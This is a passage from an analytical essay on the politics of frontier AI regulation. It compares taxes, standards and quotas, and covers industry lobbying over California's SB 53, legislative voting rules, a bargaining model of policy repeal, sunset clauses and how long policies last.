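Ideology also affects legislators' choices. In a survey of congressional staff published in 1981, Steven Kelman found that Republicans who supported pollution charges said that free markets work but showed little awareness of the economists' argument. Democratic opponents were equally ideological. The AI taxes proposed in 2026 came mostly from Democrats, who wanted to fund public services or share the industry's wealth. So party attitudes to a tax seem to depend on its purpose.

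### How good the evidence is

Several cases collected by Keohane and colleagues fit the theory that companies lobby for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. In the 1980s, refiners that could cheaply remove lead from petrol supported tradable permits, while small refiners fought them. DuPont supported a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, largely because it was well placed to develop substitutes. When the US government made take-off and landing slots at busy airports tradable in 1986, large airlines wanted to keep the slots they had, and newer airlines wanted an auction or a lottery for many of them.

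Other evidence conflicts with the theory. Legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against water pollution controls whether or not that producer would have gained an advantage over its competitors. One study found that limits on cotton dust raised the share prices of cotton producers, as the theory predicts, but a more comprehensive study found the opposite.

Share prices are also an indirect test, because they may show that a company gained from a rule but not that it lobbied for it. Keohane and colleagues found almost no research on whether companies spend more on lobbying when an instrument would benefit them more, and they call their own explanations plausible but unverified. They also leave unexplained why Congress used tradable permits far less than standards, when free permits could have given existing companies much the same profits.

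### Do frontier AI laws keep newcomers out?

In US pollution law, new factories usually faced stricter standards than old ones, which protected existing companies from competition. American frontier AI laws do nearly the opposite, because their compute threshold exempts most start-ups and their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The laws also do not limit how many models a developer may train or how much of its service it may sell, so they do not create scarcity that would raise its prices.

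*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies. Large technology companies are well organised and have much at stake, while each member of the public loses little, so Dickinson expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He would rely mainly on general law, such as liability for injuries. His argument is a reason to examine who influenced the details of AI laws, but the thresholds in those laws are hard to explain as a way to keep small companies out.

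The laws could still put a medium-sized developer at a disadvantage. Suppose the yearly audit in Illinois and its paperwork cost any developer $5 million. That would be 0.8 per cent of revenue for a company earning $600 million, but only 0.025 per cent for one earning $20 billion. The cost would be largest relative to revenue for a company just above the threshold, and one just below it might delay growing past it. But training a frontier model costs far more than $5 million and is a much greater barrier to entry.

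A quota on research compute would fit Buchanan and Tullock's account much better. Suppose the government limited all frontier research to 10^27 operations a year and gave four existing developers free, tradable permits for 2.5 × 10^26 each. If permits sold for 20 cents per 10^18 operations, each developer would receive permits worth $50 million. A newcomer that needed 10^26 operations would have to pay its rivals $20 million for permits before renting any chips.

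Who gains from a quota would depend heavily on its design. Calero's combined cap and tax would restrain the largest developers most and give them no permits to sell. *AI Cap-and-Trade* would allocate allowances by output, which would favour companies that already have many customers. If existing developers controlled the choice of instrument, they would find free research quotas attractive, yet no legislature has enacted any. This counts against the simplest version of Buchanan and Tullock's theory, although a cap strict enough to raise profits would also stop developers from doing research they value.

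### Who supported the rules, and why

Industry was divided over California's SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists three advocacy groups as its sponsors: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Consumer Technology Association lobbied against it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*.

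Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had mixed feelings about the earlier SB 1047 because he thought its precise testing requirements would soon be out of date. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that he liked the new bill's distinction between large and small companies. He added that Anthropic did not want to hold back its competitors, or even be accused of doing so.

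In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating the rules of other democracies. It said it intended to sign the EU's code of practice, which already contained many similar requirements. In a post about the letter, OpenAI called for national standards and warned that separate state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

Several motives could explain these positions. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law "to establish a level playing field". A developer that already tests its models and publishes its methods would spend little to comply, and might gain if a less careful rival had to catch up. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both made such commitments and still took different positions, so low compliance costs alone do not explain Anthropic's support. Its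 managers may also have believed that the bill would reduce catastrophic risk, wanted a good reputation or preferred a mild law to a stricter one later. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid duplicate paperwork, or hoped for weaker rules from Congress.

Some proposals offer developers a more direct benefit. An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. The $60 billion developer in the earlier example had an expected liability loss of $60 million. A defence that worked half the time would cut that loss by $30 million, giving the developer a financial reason to support certification even if the certificate did little for safety.

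Donors have funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours a national framework over separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The donors clearly care who writes AI law, but their spending doesn't show whether they would choose a standard over a tax, because the main contest has been over how strict the standards should be and which level of government should set them.

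Industry groups opposed SB 53 even though it contained no tax, which suggests that they expected it to cost their members money or limit their freedom. If the law had worked like a profitable quota, they would have had a reason to welcome it. Developers will probably resist a large tax more strongly than a light standard, whether or not they want either.

### What voters can see

Voters notice a tax more easily than a standard. Under the 10 per cent token tax that Irwin and colleagues use as an example, the bill for a $20 monthly subscription would show $2 of tax. If a testing requirement raised the company's costs by the same amount, the price might rise to $22 with no mention of the law. Keohane and colleagues argue that politicians prefer standards partly because standards hide costs this way, even when a tax would achieve the same result for less.

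Politicians can also pass a strict-sounding standard as a symbol and weaken it through exemptions or poor enforcement, as Congress did in environmental laws that Keohane and colleagues cite. California's rules about catastrophes could be similarly symbolic, since the maximum fine for breaking them is only $1 million, although legislators may have expected publicity to influence companies more than the fines.

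Voters may also dislike a tax because they distrust the government to spend the money well. Buchanan and Tullock claimed that even people who both cause and suffer a harm might choose equal quotas over a tax. In a reply, Main and Baird (1976) showed that this reasoning is wrong if the government returns all the money in equal shares, because then everyone prefers the tax.

In a simple example, two people each buy 10 units of a good at $10 per unit. At price P, one buys 20 − P units and the other buys 15 − P/2, so the first reacts more strongly to a price rise. A tax of $4 per unit cuts their purchases to 6 and 8 units and raises $56, or $28 per person. An equal quota with the same total would limit each to 7 units.

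| | Loss to the first person | Loss to the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | $4.50 | $9.00 |
| Tax, with refunds worth their full value | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| Tax, if each dollar returned is worth 95 cents to them | $5.40 | $9.40 |

Both prefer the tax when they value the refund fully. If they think that just 5 per cent of the money is wasted, both prefer the quotas. Main and Baird thought this was the real explanation for equal limits. The result also suggests that an AI tax's popularity can depend on how the revenue is used. Sanders's promise of yearly payments addresses this problem more directly than a tax whose revenue goes into the general budget.

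### What people in seven countries prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They recruited at least 2,000 people in each country, with quotas for age, gender and education.

The main part was a conjoint experiment, in which people compare invented proposals with different combinations of features. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from government or from technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated every proposal from 1 to 7. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the features at random so that they could estimate how much each one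 affected people's choices.

A proposal's aim had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. That was roughly four times the gap between government and company rules, or between international and national ones. The preference for safety appeared in all three fields of use and was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. In China it was too small to rule out chance.

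The countries differed more over who should write the rules. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government, people in Brazil slightly preferred companies, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Americans were undecided between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety. Left-right ideology made no clear difference, but highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did. If legislators listen mainly to such people, they may underestimate how much the wider public wants safety rules.

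The survey helps explain why a politician would want to pass an AI safety law, but it provides little evidence about which instrument voters want. Respondents did not have to choose between a tax and a standard, and "people's safety against AI harms" is an attractive goal when nobody has been told that a safer rule would raise prices. The three fields of use also omit the training and release of frontier models, where most catastrophic risk arises. A better test would offer voters the same reduction in risk in return for either a visible tax or a less visible price rise.

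### Votes needed for a tax and for a standard

California's constitution makes taxes harder to pass than standards. An ordinary bill needs a majority in each house, but since Proposition 26 in 2010, any change in state law that raises any taxpayer's tax has needed two-thirds. In the US Senate, ending debate on a bill normally takes 60 of the 100 votes. But reconciliation, a budget procedure that limits debate, allows a bill about taxes and spending to pass with a simple majority.

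| | Standard | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate | 21 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| California Assembly | 41 of 80 | 54 of 80 |
| US Senate | Normally 60 of 100 to end debate | 51 through reconciliation, or 50 and the vice president |

A governor or president can veto a standards bill or a tax bill. Otherwise, the voting rules make standards easier to pass in California and taxes easier to pass in Congress.

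California defines taxes broadly but excludes fines and charges that cover the reasonable costs of regulation. A simple majority of legislators could therefore make developers pay for inspectors, as New York does. A charge based on expected harm would almost certainly count as a tax, because our developer's $500 million bill would far exceed the cost of inspecting it. It is less certain whether auctioned permits would count as one. When California extended its carbon trading system in 2017, legislators passed the extension by a two-thirds vote to protect it against a legal challenge.

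The two-thirds rule makes a tax harder to pass but does not always block it. Democrats won 30 of the 40 Senate seats and 60 of the 80 Assembly seats for the 2025–26 session, so they could have passed a tax without Republican votes if no more than three of their senators and six of their Assembly members had refused. The Senate vote on SB 53 is weak evidence of support for a tax. The bill received 37 votes to 0, ten more than a tax would have needed, according to the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But senators voted before Wiener added the main safety duties, and a charge of hundreds of millions of dollars would have met much stronger opposition.

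In the US Senate, the Byrd rule keeps most standards out of reconciliation. It lets any senator object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. Setting the objection aside takes 60 votes. In 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, concluded that a $15 minimum wage could not be included under the rule. In 2022 Democrats used reconciliation to pass a charge on methane emissions from oil and gas facilities, with the vice president breaking a 50–50 tie. Congress could pass a tax on tokens or compute the same way, but not a duty to publish a safety framework.

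Legislators can sometimes build a safety incentive into a tax. A tax with a lower rate for models that pass an audit would change federal revenue and also reward safety. But if the tax raised almost nothing and served mainly to force developers into audits, a senator could object that its budget effect was incidental. Reconciliation is also of little use to a minority party. Republicans controlled both houses in 2026, so the Democrats who proposed AI taxes could not pass them this way by themselves. The FRONTIER Act, which sets standards, would need support from both parties in the Senate, and its House sponsors come from both.

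The European Union, like California, generally requires broader agreement for a tax than for regulation. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved the AI Act under a procedure that requires the support of at least 55 per cent of the states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An EU tax would generally need all 27 governments to agree, so one country that hoped to attract data centres could block it.

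California and the EU therefore chose the instrument that their voting rules make easier to pass. But New York and Illinois also chose standards, even though they can pass taxes by a simple majority and could have added a charge on risk. They copied much of California's law, so California's two-thirds rule for taxes may have influenced them indirectly.

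## Why legislators may agree on an instrument that is easier to repeal

A legislator who doubts that a law is needed has to consider how hard it will be to repeal. If the doubts prove right, repeal will normally need the consent of the people who wanted the law, and they may refuse. The legislator may therefore prefer a clumsy, expensive rule to an efficient one, because even the supporters of a clumsy rule are more likely to want to drop it one day.

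*Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this idea. The theory needs two veto players who disagree about when regulation is worthwhile, and circumstances that may change after they decide. It does not depend on lobbyists, voters who overlook hidden costs or legislators who misunderstand economics.

### A constructed example with two periods

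Consider an example with invented numbers. Two veto players must both agree to adopt a rule on frontier AI, and both must agree to repeal it. One (the supporter) favours regulation and the other (the sceptic) has doubts. In the first period the need for regulation is high, perhaps because criminals have begun to use new models against hospitals. In the second period the need is equally likely to be high or low. It might be low because developers have found a cheap way to block such attacks. In that period the players vote only on whether to keep or repeal the rule in force.

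The table shows what each player gains or loses in one period, compared with having no rule.

| | Supporter, high need | Supporter, low need | Sceptic, high need | Sceptic, low need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 10 | 2 | 3 | −10 |
| Standard | 6 | −1 | 1 | −11 |

The tax is better than the standard for both players, whatever the need. If there were only one period, they would adopt the tax immediately.

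With two periods, the sceptic has to predict the second vote. If need is low and the tax is in force, the supporter still gains 2 from it and blocks repeal, so the sceptic loses 10. If the standard is in force, the supporter would lose 1 by keeping it, so she agrees to repeal and the sceptic loses nothing. If need is high, both players want to keep whichever rule is in force.

The sceptic therefore expects 3 + ½ × 3 + ½ × (−10) = −0.5 from the tax. He expects 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 from the standard, so he rejects the tax and accepts the standard. The supporter expects 16 from the tax and only 9 from the standard, but she accepts the standard because the alternative is no rule.

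The supporter would do better if she could promise to repeal the tax when the need for it falls. But the sceptic has no reason to believe her, since she will then gain from keeping the tax. The standard solves this problem because she will want to repeal it when the need falls, even if she has made no promise.

### When the sceptic would accept the tax

The sceptic's answer depends on how likely need is to fall. If the chance of low need is *r*, he expects 3 + 3(1 − r) − 10r = 6 − 13r from the tax, so he prefers it to no rule when *r* is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. He expects 2 − r from the standard, so he prefers the standard to the tax unless *r* is below one-third. Between one-third and 6/13, the result depends on which player makes the offer.

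The sceptic's answer also depends on how much the two players' payoffs differ. If the supporter's payoff from the tax when need is low were −1 instead of 2, she would agree to repeal it in that case. The sceptic would then expect 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 from the tax, and both would choose it over the standard.

If the players disagree more widely, they may not agree on the standard either. If the supporter gained 1 from the standard when need was low, she would block repeal of either rule. The sceptic would expect −0.5 from the tax and 1 + 0.5 − 5.5 = −4 from the standard, so he would refuse both. The standard helps the players reach agreement only when they disagree about repealing the tax but agree about repealing the standard.

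### The full model

The general model has infinitely many periods. Each period begins with a status quo, which may be no rule, the efficient instrument or the inefficient one. Both players observe the current need for regulation, θ. One of them, chosen at random, then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the status quo remains unless the other accepts. The resulting policy becomes the next period's status quo.

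A player's payoff in one period is zero without a rule, θ − w with the efficient instrument and θ − w − e with the inefficient one, where θ is the level of need. A player wants the efficient instrument once need exceeds *w*, which is lower for the supporter. The inefficient instrument reduces the payoff by a further *e*, which is positive for both players. The constructed example differs slightly because its players do not gain equally when need rises.

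The example left out renegotiation, which is possible when legislators can make offers. Suppose need falls while the standard is in force. If the sceptic makes the offer, he proposes repeal and the supporter accepts. But if the supporter makes the offer, she can propose replacing the standard with the tax. The sceptic accepts because he loses 10 under the tax and would lose 11 if the standard stayed, so he is left with the rule he was trying to avoid.

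Austen-Smith and colleagues work out what this means when there are two periods. Both players would adopt the tax in a second period of high need whatever they had done before, so only a second period of low need matters to the comparison. Let *b* be the chance that the supporter makes the second offer. With the example's numbers and no discounting of the future:

1. The sceptic refuses the tax in the first period if his immediate gain is smaller than his expected loss from being stuck with it. His gain is 3 and his expected loss is ½ × 10 = 5, so he refuses.
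2. He accepts the standard if his immediate gain is at least as large as his expected loss from a later switch to the tax. His gain is 1 and his expected loss is ½ × b × 10 = 5b, so he accepts only if *b* is at most 20 per cent.

Renegotiation therefore makes the standard much less attractive. If each player had an even chance of making the second offer, the sceptic would refuse both instruments. A sceptic who expects supporters to control the legislature's agenda has little reason to accept a rule just because it is inefficient.

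When bargaining has no final round, players also worry about the status quo they leave for later rounds. Austen-Smith and colleagues look for equilibria in which each player's strategy depends only on the current need, the status quo and the offer, and not on past favours or grudges. Whenever such an equilibrium includes the inefficient instrument, the players repeal it under a wider range of conditions than they would the efficient one.

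In one typical pattern, legislators adopt nothing when need is low. When need is fairly high, they agree on the standard, whoever makes the offer. When it is extremely high, the sceptic would accept even the tax, so each legislator proposes the instrument he or she prefers.

The inefficient instrument is most useful when it is only slightly worse for the sceptic than the efficient one. It must also be bad enough for the supporter that she will give it up later. Making it even worse for her never rules it out, because she will agree to repeal it more readily and, if the need for a rule is high enough, will still prefer it to no rule. However wasteful the instrument is, there is some combination of patience and changing conditions under which the players use it in every equilibrium.

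As in the example, this happens only when polarisation is moderate. Legislators who mostly agree can easily repeal an efficient rule, and legislators who agree on almost nothing cannot repeal even an inefficient one. Requiring a larger majority increases polarisation in this sense, because it gives a veto to legislators with more extreme views.

Within a given political system, the players use the inefficient instrument only when they expect conditions to change soon enough. But a system where conditions always change quickly will not necessarily use it more than one where they change slowly. Frequent change makes the supporter less willing to repeal a rule, since she may need it again soon, which reduces the sceptic's expected advantage from the instrument.

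Banning the inefficient instrument could make both legislators worse off. In the constructed example with only a keep-or-repeal vote, a ban on standards would leave no rule at all, and the legislators would lose their expected gains of 9 and 1.5. The model includes only these two legislators, so it does not show that the public would be better off with the standard.

### How far the historical cases support it

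Austen-Smith and colleagues illustrate the theory with US climate policy. Republicans in Congress blocked a market-based policy, and in 2015 the Obama administration regulated power plants directly. Some Republicans may have expected direct regulation to be easier to undo. The conservative commentator Jim Manzi warned in 2008 that a carbon tax would probably be "a one-way door", but Australia later repealed one.

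This case fits the theory only loosely. In the theory, repeal becomes possible because the supporter herself no longer wants the rule. But the next administration could start replacing the power plant rules without the consent of the Democrats who had wanted them. The rules were easier to repeal because an agency had made them under an existing statute, and they would have been just as easy to repeal if they had been efficient.

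Their other American case is the Dodd–Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. They read its complexity as a concession liberals made to get some regulation, and note that the House voted 233 to 186 in June 2017 to undo significant parts of the act. But the Senate never passed that bill. The vote shows that sceptics wanted repeal, but not that supporters were ready to agree.

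### Do AI safety standards cost their supporters enough?

The theory can explain frontier AI law only if supporters of regulation are willing to keep a tax, but not a standard, in quiet times. This could happen if better safeguards cut the chance that the developer in the earlier sections causes a $500 billion disaster to one in 10,000, from one in 1,000. Expected harm would fall to $50 million. Three more months of tests would still cost $50 million but would now prevent only $25 million of expected harm.

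A standard that required the tests would waste $25 million on every release, so a supporter who counted the costs to everyone would agree to repeal the standard. Under a Pigouvian tax, the developer would skip the tests, pay the treasury $50 million and release the model, and nothing would be wasted. The supporter would see little reason to repeal the tax, while a sceptic who cared about the developer's costs would want to repeal it.

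Revenue makes a tax even harder to give up, and on this point the theory fits AI well. People who counted on the House token tax for child care jobs, or on Sanders's yearly payments, would still want the money if catastrophic risk turned out to be tiny.

This argument applies less well to the standards that legislatures have enacted, because those standards cost little. If a yearly audit and its paperwork cost $5 million for each of ten developers, the total would be about 15 cents per US resident a year. A disclosure law costs even less. A supporter who came to think the danger was small would gain almost nothing from repeal and might keep the law in case she was wrong.

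The history of the bills also counts against the theory, in which the sceptic accepts the instrument that is more burdensome for the same protection. Newsom and Hochul each accepted a frontier AI law only in a lighter form. This doesn't test the theory cleanly, because the stricter bills might also have given more protection, and nobody had offered the governors an equally protective tax for comparison.

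### Would supporters agree to repeal?

Even a costly standard gives the sceptic a chance to repeal it only if both players can recognise that the need for it has fallen. A long period without an AI catastrophe may mean that the danger was never serious or that the standard is working. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, people still put the danger at about 8 per cent after 20 years without a catastrophe, which many supporters of regulation would consider far too high a risk.

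The same uncertainty makes one of the theory's assumptions realistic. Austen-Smith and colleagues assume that the players cannot sign a contract that ends the tax when it is less needed, because no neutral body can establish how much it is needed. If assessors could measure frontier risk reliably, a legislature could tie the law to their measurements, and an efficient instrument would no longer be hard to remove.

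Supporters often expect more capable models to be more dangerous. If the sceptic agreed, he would put the chance of low need below 6/13 and could accept the tax in the constructed example. The theory therefore applies only to a sceptic who accepts regulation today but thinks it may soon be unnecessary. Someone who sees no danger in frontier models would refuse any costly rule.

Voting rules can also make a tax easier to repeal than a standard. California requires a two-thirds vote to raise a tax but only a simple majority to repeal one. In the US Senate, reconciliation would let a bare majority repeal a tax on compute, but normally not a safety standard. A senator who wanted an instrument that is easy to repeal would therefore have a reason to choose the tax, contrary to the theory.

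The European Union is closer to the model. Adopting or ending an EU-wide tax would generally require unanimity, so one government that liked the revenue could keep the tax in force, whereas a smaller group could repeal a standard. A sceptical government therefore had a reason to resist an AI tax even if it thought the tax efficient, although it could also have vetoed the tax at the start.

### A tax that expires

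The theory also has to explain why the players would choose a poor instrument when they could put an end date on a good one. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A sceptic with a veto can then end the law by refusing to renew it, without needing the supporter's consent to repeal it.

In the constructed example, suppose the tax expires after the first period. If need stays high, both players vote to renew it. If need falls, the sceptic lets it lapse.

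| | Supporter's expected gain | Sceptic's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent tax | 16 | −0.5 |
| Permanent standard | 9 | 1.5 |
| Tax with a sunset clause | 15 | 4.5 |

Both players prefer the expiring tax to the standard, and the supporter's payoff is only 1 lower than under the permanent tax. So if sunset clauses are available and work as intended, ease of repeal alone cannot explain why the players would choose a standard in this example.

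An earlier version of the paper, *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018), gives an example in which the players still choose the standard. Both players want a rule when need is high, neither wants one when need is low, and only the supporter, not the sceptic, wants one when need is medium. The players can adopt any policy permanently or for one period, after which the previous status quo returns.

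After a one-period tax expires, the status quo is again no rule, so the sceptic can refuse every proposal if need is then middling. After a permanent standard, refusing would leave the standard in force, so he accepts a one-period tax in its place, which he prefers to the standard. The supporter can repeat this offer for as long as need stays middling. When need becomes low, both players agree to remove the standard permanently.

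The supporter gives up some benefit at the start to get this advantage. If the standard gives her 6 in the first period and the temporary tax would have given her 10, she loses 4. If she then gains 3 from a temporary tax in each period of middling need, two such periods more than make up for the loss.

The result holds only if the supporter controls the offers when need is middling or high, and the extra cost of the standard is small for both players. The sceptic would gladly accept the temporary tax in the first period, but she does not offer it. The example proves that sunset clauses need not eliminate inefficient instruments, but not that legislators often reason this way. Austen-Smith and colleagues leave a full analysis of sunsets to later work.

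They also point to a practical drawback of sunsets, which force legislators to spend time on a law at a fixed date even if nothing has changed. Legislators need to revisit a permanent standard only when there is a case for repeal. For AI, however, a fixed date could be useful, because legislators might otherwise neglect an outdated threshold.

### Do sunset clauses win votes?

Austen-Smith and colleagues call sunsets the exception in US law and say that Congress has used them mainly for procedural reasons. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) finds that laws that expire unless reauthorised make up a significant share of Congress's work, and shows that colonial legislatures and the early Congresses also relied heavily on temporary laws. Both descriptions can be right if most statutes are permanent but Congress votes repeatedly on the temporary ones.

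More recently, Colorado adopted a sunset provision in 1976, and many states now use them regularly, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. The centre's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes a different kind of bargain, in which a legislature uses the threat of expiry to influence the boards and agencies it reviews. New York could use such a review to keep control of its new AI office without putting developers' duties at risk.

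A sunset clause should in principle appeal to a law's opponents, because it gives them a second chance to fight the law and makes supporters argue for renewal. Supporters may accept the clause because they expect the law to work well and win over doubters. *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) tested whether including a sunset clause helps a bill pass, using bills from the 2007–2008 US Congress.

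Sponsors may add sunsets to bills that are already in trouble, so simply comparing bills with and without sunsets would mislead. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the number of children a legislator had as a source of variation in the choice to include a sunset. They estimated that a sunset raised a bill's chance of becoming law by 60 per cent on average, and by about 20 per cent for the bills that actually had one. The method works only if family size affects a bill's chances through the sunset alone. This is a strong assumption, and the estimates are suggestive at best, because family size may also be correlated with a legislator's age, religion or party.

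Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. They asked 1,639 US adults about proposed laws on drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Each law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and had either no sunset, an ordinary sunset or one that depended on an evaluation of the law.

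In Underhill and Ayres's experiment, sunsets made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Sunsets also did not raise support overall. Underhill and Ayres suggest several explanations, including that liberals are more interested in evidence about whether a policy works, but the experiment was not designed to test which explanation is right.

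If legislators behaved like these respondents, a sunset would do little to win conservative votes for a liberal AI tax. But the respondents were members of the public surveyed in autumn 2019. They had no veto to bargain with, whereas a legislator knows he may hold a deciding vote when the law expires. The federal AI bill had a three-year expiry in its June draft but not in its July version, so its bipartisan sponsors evidently did not consider a sunset essential to their agreement.

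### What happens when the date arrives

The sunset clause in the US assault weapons ban worked as a sceptic of the ban would hope. Congress passed the ban in 1994 as part of a larger crime law and limited it to ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension to another gun bill, then rejected that bill. House leaders never held a vote on an extension, and the ban expired that September. Later attempts to reinstate it have failed.

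The sunset gave the ban's opponents the advantage of the status quo, because they only had to prevent a new law. If the ban had been permanent, they would have needed to pass a repeal through a Senate in which 52 members had just voted to keep it.

By contrast, Congress extended the tax cuts of 2001 when they were due to expire. It had passed them through reconciliation, where the Byrd rule also restricts bills that increase deficits beyond the years the budget covers, and this gave legislators a reason to end the cuts after 2010. The extension, passed at the end of that year, included the lower rates on dividends and capital gains that dated from 2003 (Kysar 2011, *Lasting Legislation*). A law passed at the start of 2013 made most of the income tax cuts permanent, except for the highest earners.

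The tax cuts of 2017 followed much the same course. According to Underhill and Ayres, the cuts' expiry dates helped reduce the projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics expected a later Congress to renew the cuts, and in 2025 Congress made most of the expiring individual cuts permanent. The expiry dates served largely to satisfy budget rules and make the cuts look cheaper, and few people planned on the cuts ending.

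The gun ban and the tax cuts differed mostly in what would happen without renewal. Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that returns when a temporary law ends. When the gun ban ended, people could buy the weapons again, which suited the legislators who could block renewal. As the tax cuts neared their end, most households faced a tax rise, and even Democrats who had opposed the cuts for the rich did not want that.

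A sunset clause therefore protects a sceptic less than the constructed example suggests. He can refuse to renew an AI tax, but if its revenue pays for child care, his refusal would close child care centres. He might vote to renew the tax even though he would never have agreed to a permanent one. He would face less pressure to renew a safety standard with a sunset clause, because households don't receive payments from audits.

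Kysar also doubts the common argument that sunsets generally give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. An expiry date alone does not show whether an AI model is dangerous. Incident reports and audits might, if the law required them early enough for legislators to study the results before the vote.

If a federal AI law expired, the rules left in force would depend on what the states had done. Any state laws it had displaced would probably become enforceable again, so a sceptic in Congress who disliked California's and New York's rules more than the federal ones would have a reason to renew it. If the states had no such rules, the sceptic could end federal regulation by letting the law expire.

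## Which policies get repealed and which last

Most laws have no expiry date, so they stay in force until someone acts against them. Opponents can act in several ways, some of which need far fewer people to agree than others.

### Repeal, weakening and non-enforcement

Repealing a US federal statute takes the same votes as passing a new one. Weakening one can be easier. If a statute lets an agency write the detailed rules, a later head of that agency can rewrite them, subject to court review. Legislators can also weaken an earlier reform by passing new policies that defeat its purpose. The political scientist Eric Patashnik calls this "smothering", according to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008).

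Officials can also stop enforcing a law without repealing it. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny people the vote because of their race. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, point out that it went unenforced for generations, although no one organized a campaign to repeal it. Congress had a similar effect on car makers in July 2025, when it kept the federal fuel-economy standards but cut the penalty for missing them to zero.

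Frontier AI laws can be weakened in all of these ways. For example, California's attorney general could stop enforcing the civil penalties by declining to sue, whereas repeal would need votes in the legislature. A study that counts only repeals will therefore overstate how durable policies are.

### How long policies last

Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, traced more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. According to his abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing a referendum made the policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in operation 20, 40 or even 100 years later.

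Freitas-Groff compared policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed, using votes within 2.5 points of the threshold for passage. A measure that wins 51 per cent of the vote probably has about as much support as one that wins 49 per cent, so a large difference in what happens to them later is likely to come from the result of the vote. A century later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed, many of which passed at a later attempt.

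He thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. He found no sign that policies won people over or built their own support. The original vote had somewhat less long-run effect on policies likely to attract more interest afterwards, which is a reason not to apply his average to AI.

Federal programmes change faster. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed the domestic programmes set up between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often restructured or ended them, most likely when the party balance in Congress had shifted a long way since the programme began. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that a programme in its first ten years has a 4 to 5 per cent chance each year of being changed or ended. At that rate, 34 to 40 per cent would be changed or ended within the decade.

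The two results differ partly because Freitas-Groff counts a policy as surviving if some version of it is in place, while Berry and colleagues count restructuring as a change. Many federal programmes also depend on Congress for money each year. A duty to publish a safety framework can stay in force without annual funding, although the office that enforces it may need that money.

Major repeals are even rarer. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) searched newspapers and reference works and found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. They then used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate what leads to earlier repeal.

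Congress was most likely to repeal a law when the majority party was united and had recently returned from a long time in the minority. Ragusa (2015), in *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation*, gives the example of the Republicans, who took control of both houses in 1995 after decades in which they had rarely controlled either. In his model, one standard deviation more unity would have roughly tripled their chance of repealing a law (a 208 per cent increase). More unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both houses throughout the previous decade.

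Even a determined majority can fail to repeal a law. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, before they won Congress and the presidency. Ragusa and Birkhead recount in *Congress in Reverse* that they still could not repeal most of it in 2017. Mayhew and Yan identify three major drives since 1900 to repeal domestic measures. The drive against the national ban on alcohol succeeded, but those against the health law and part of a 1947 labour law failed.

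### Companies that invest in a policy and then defend it

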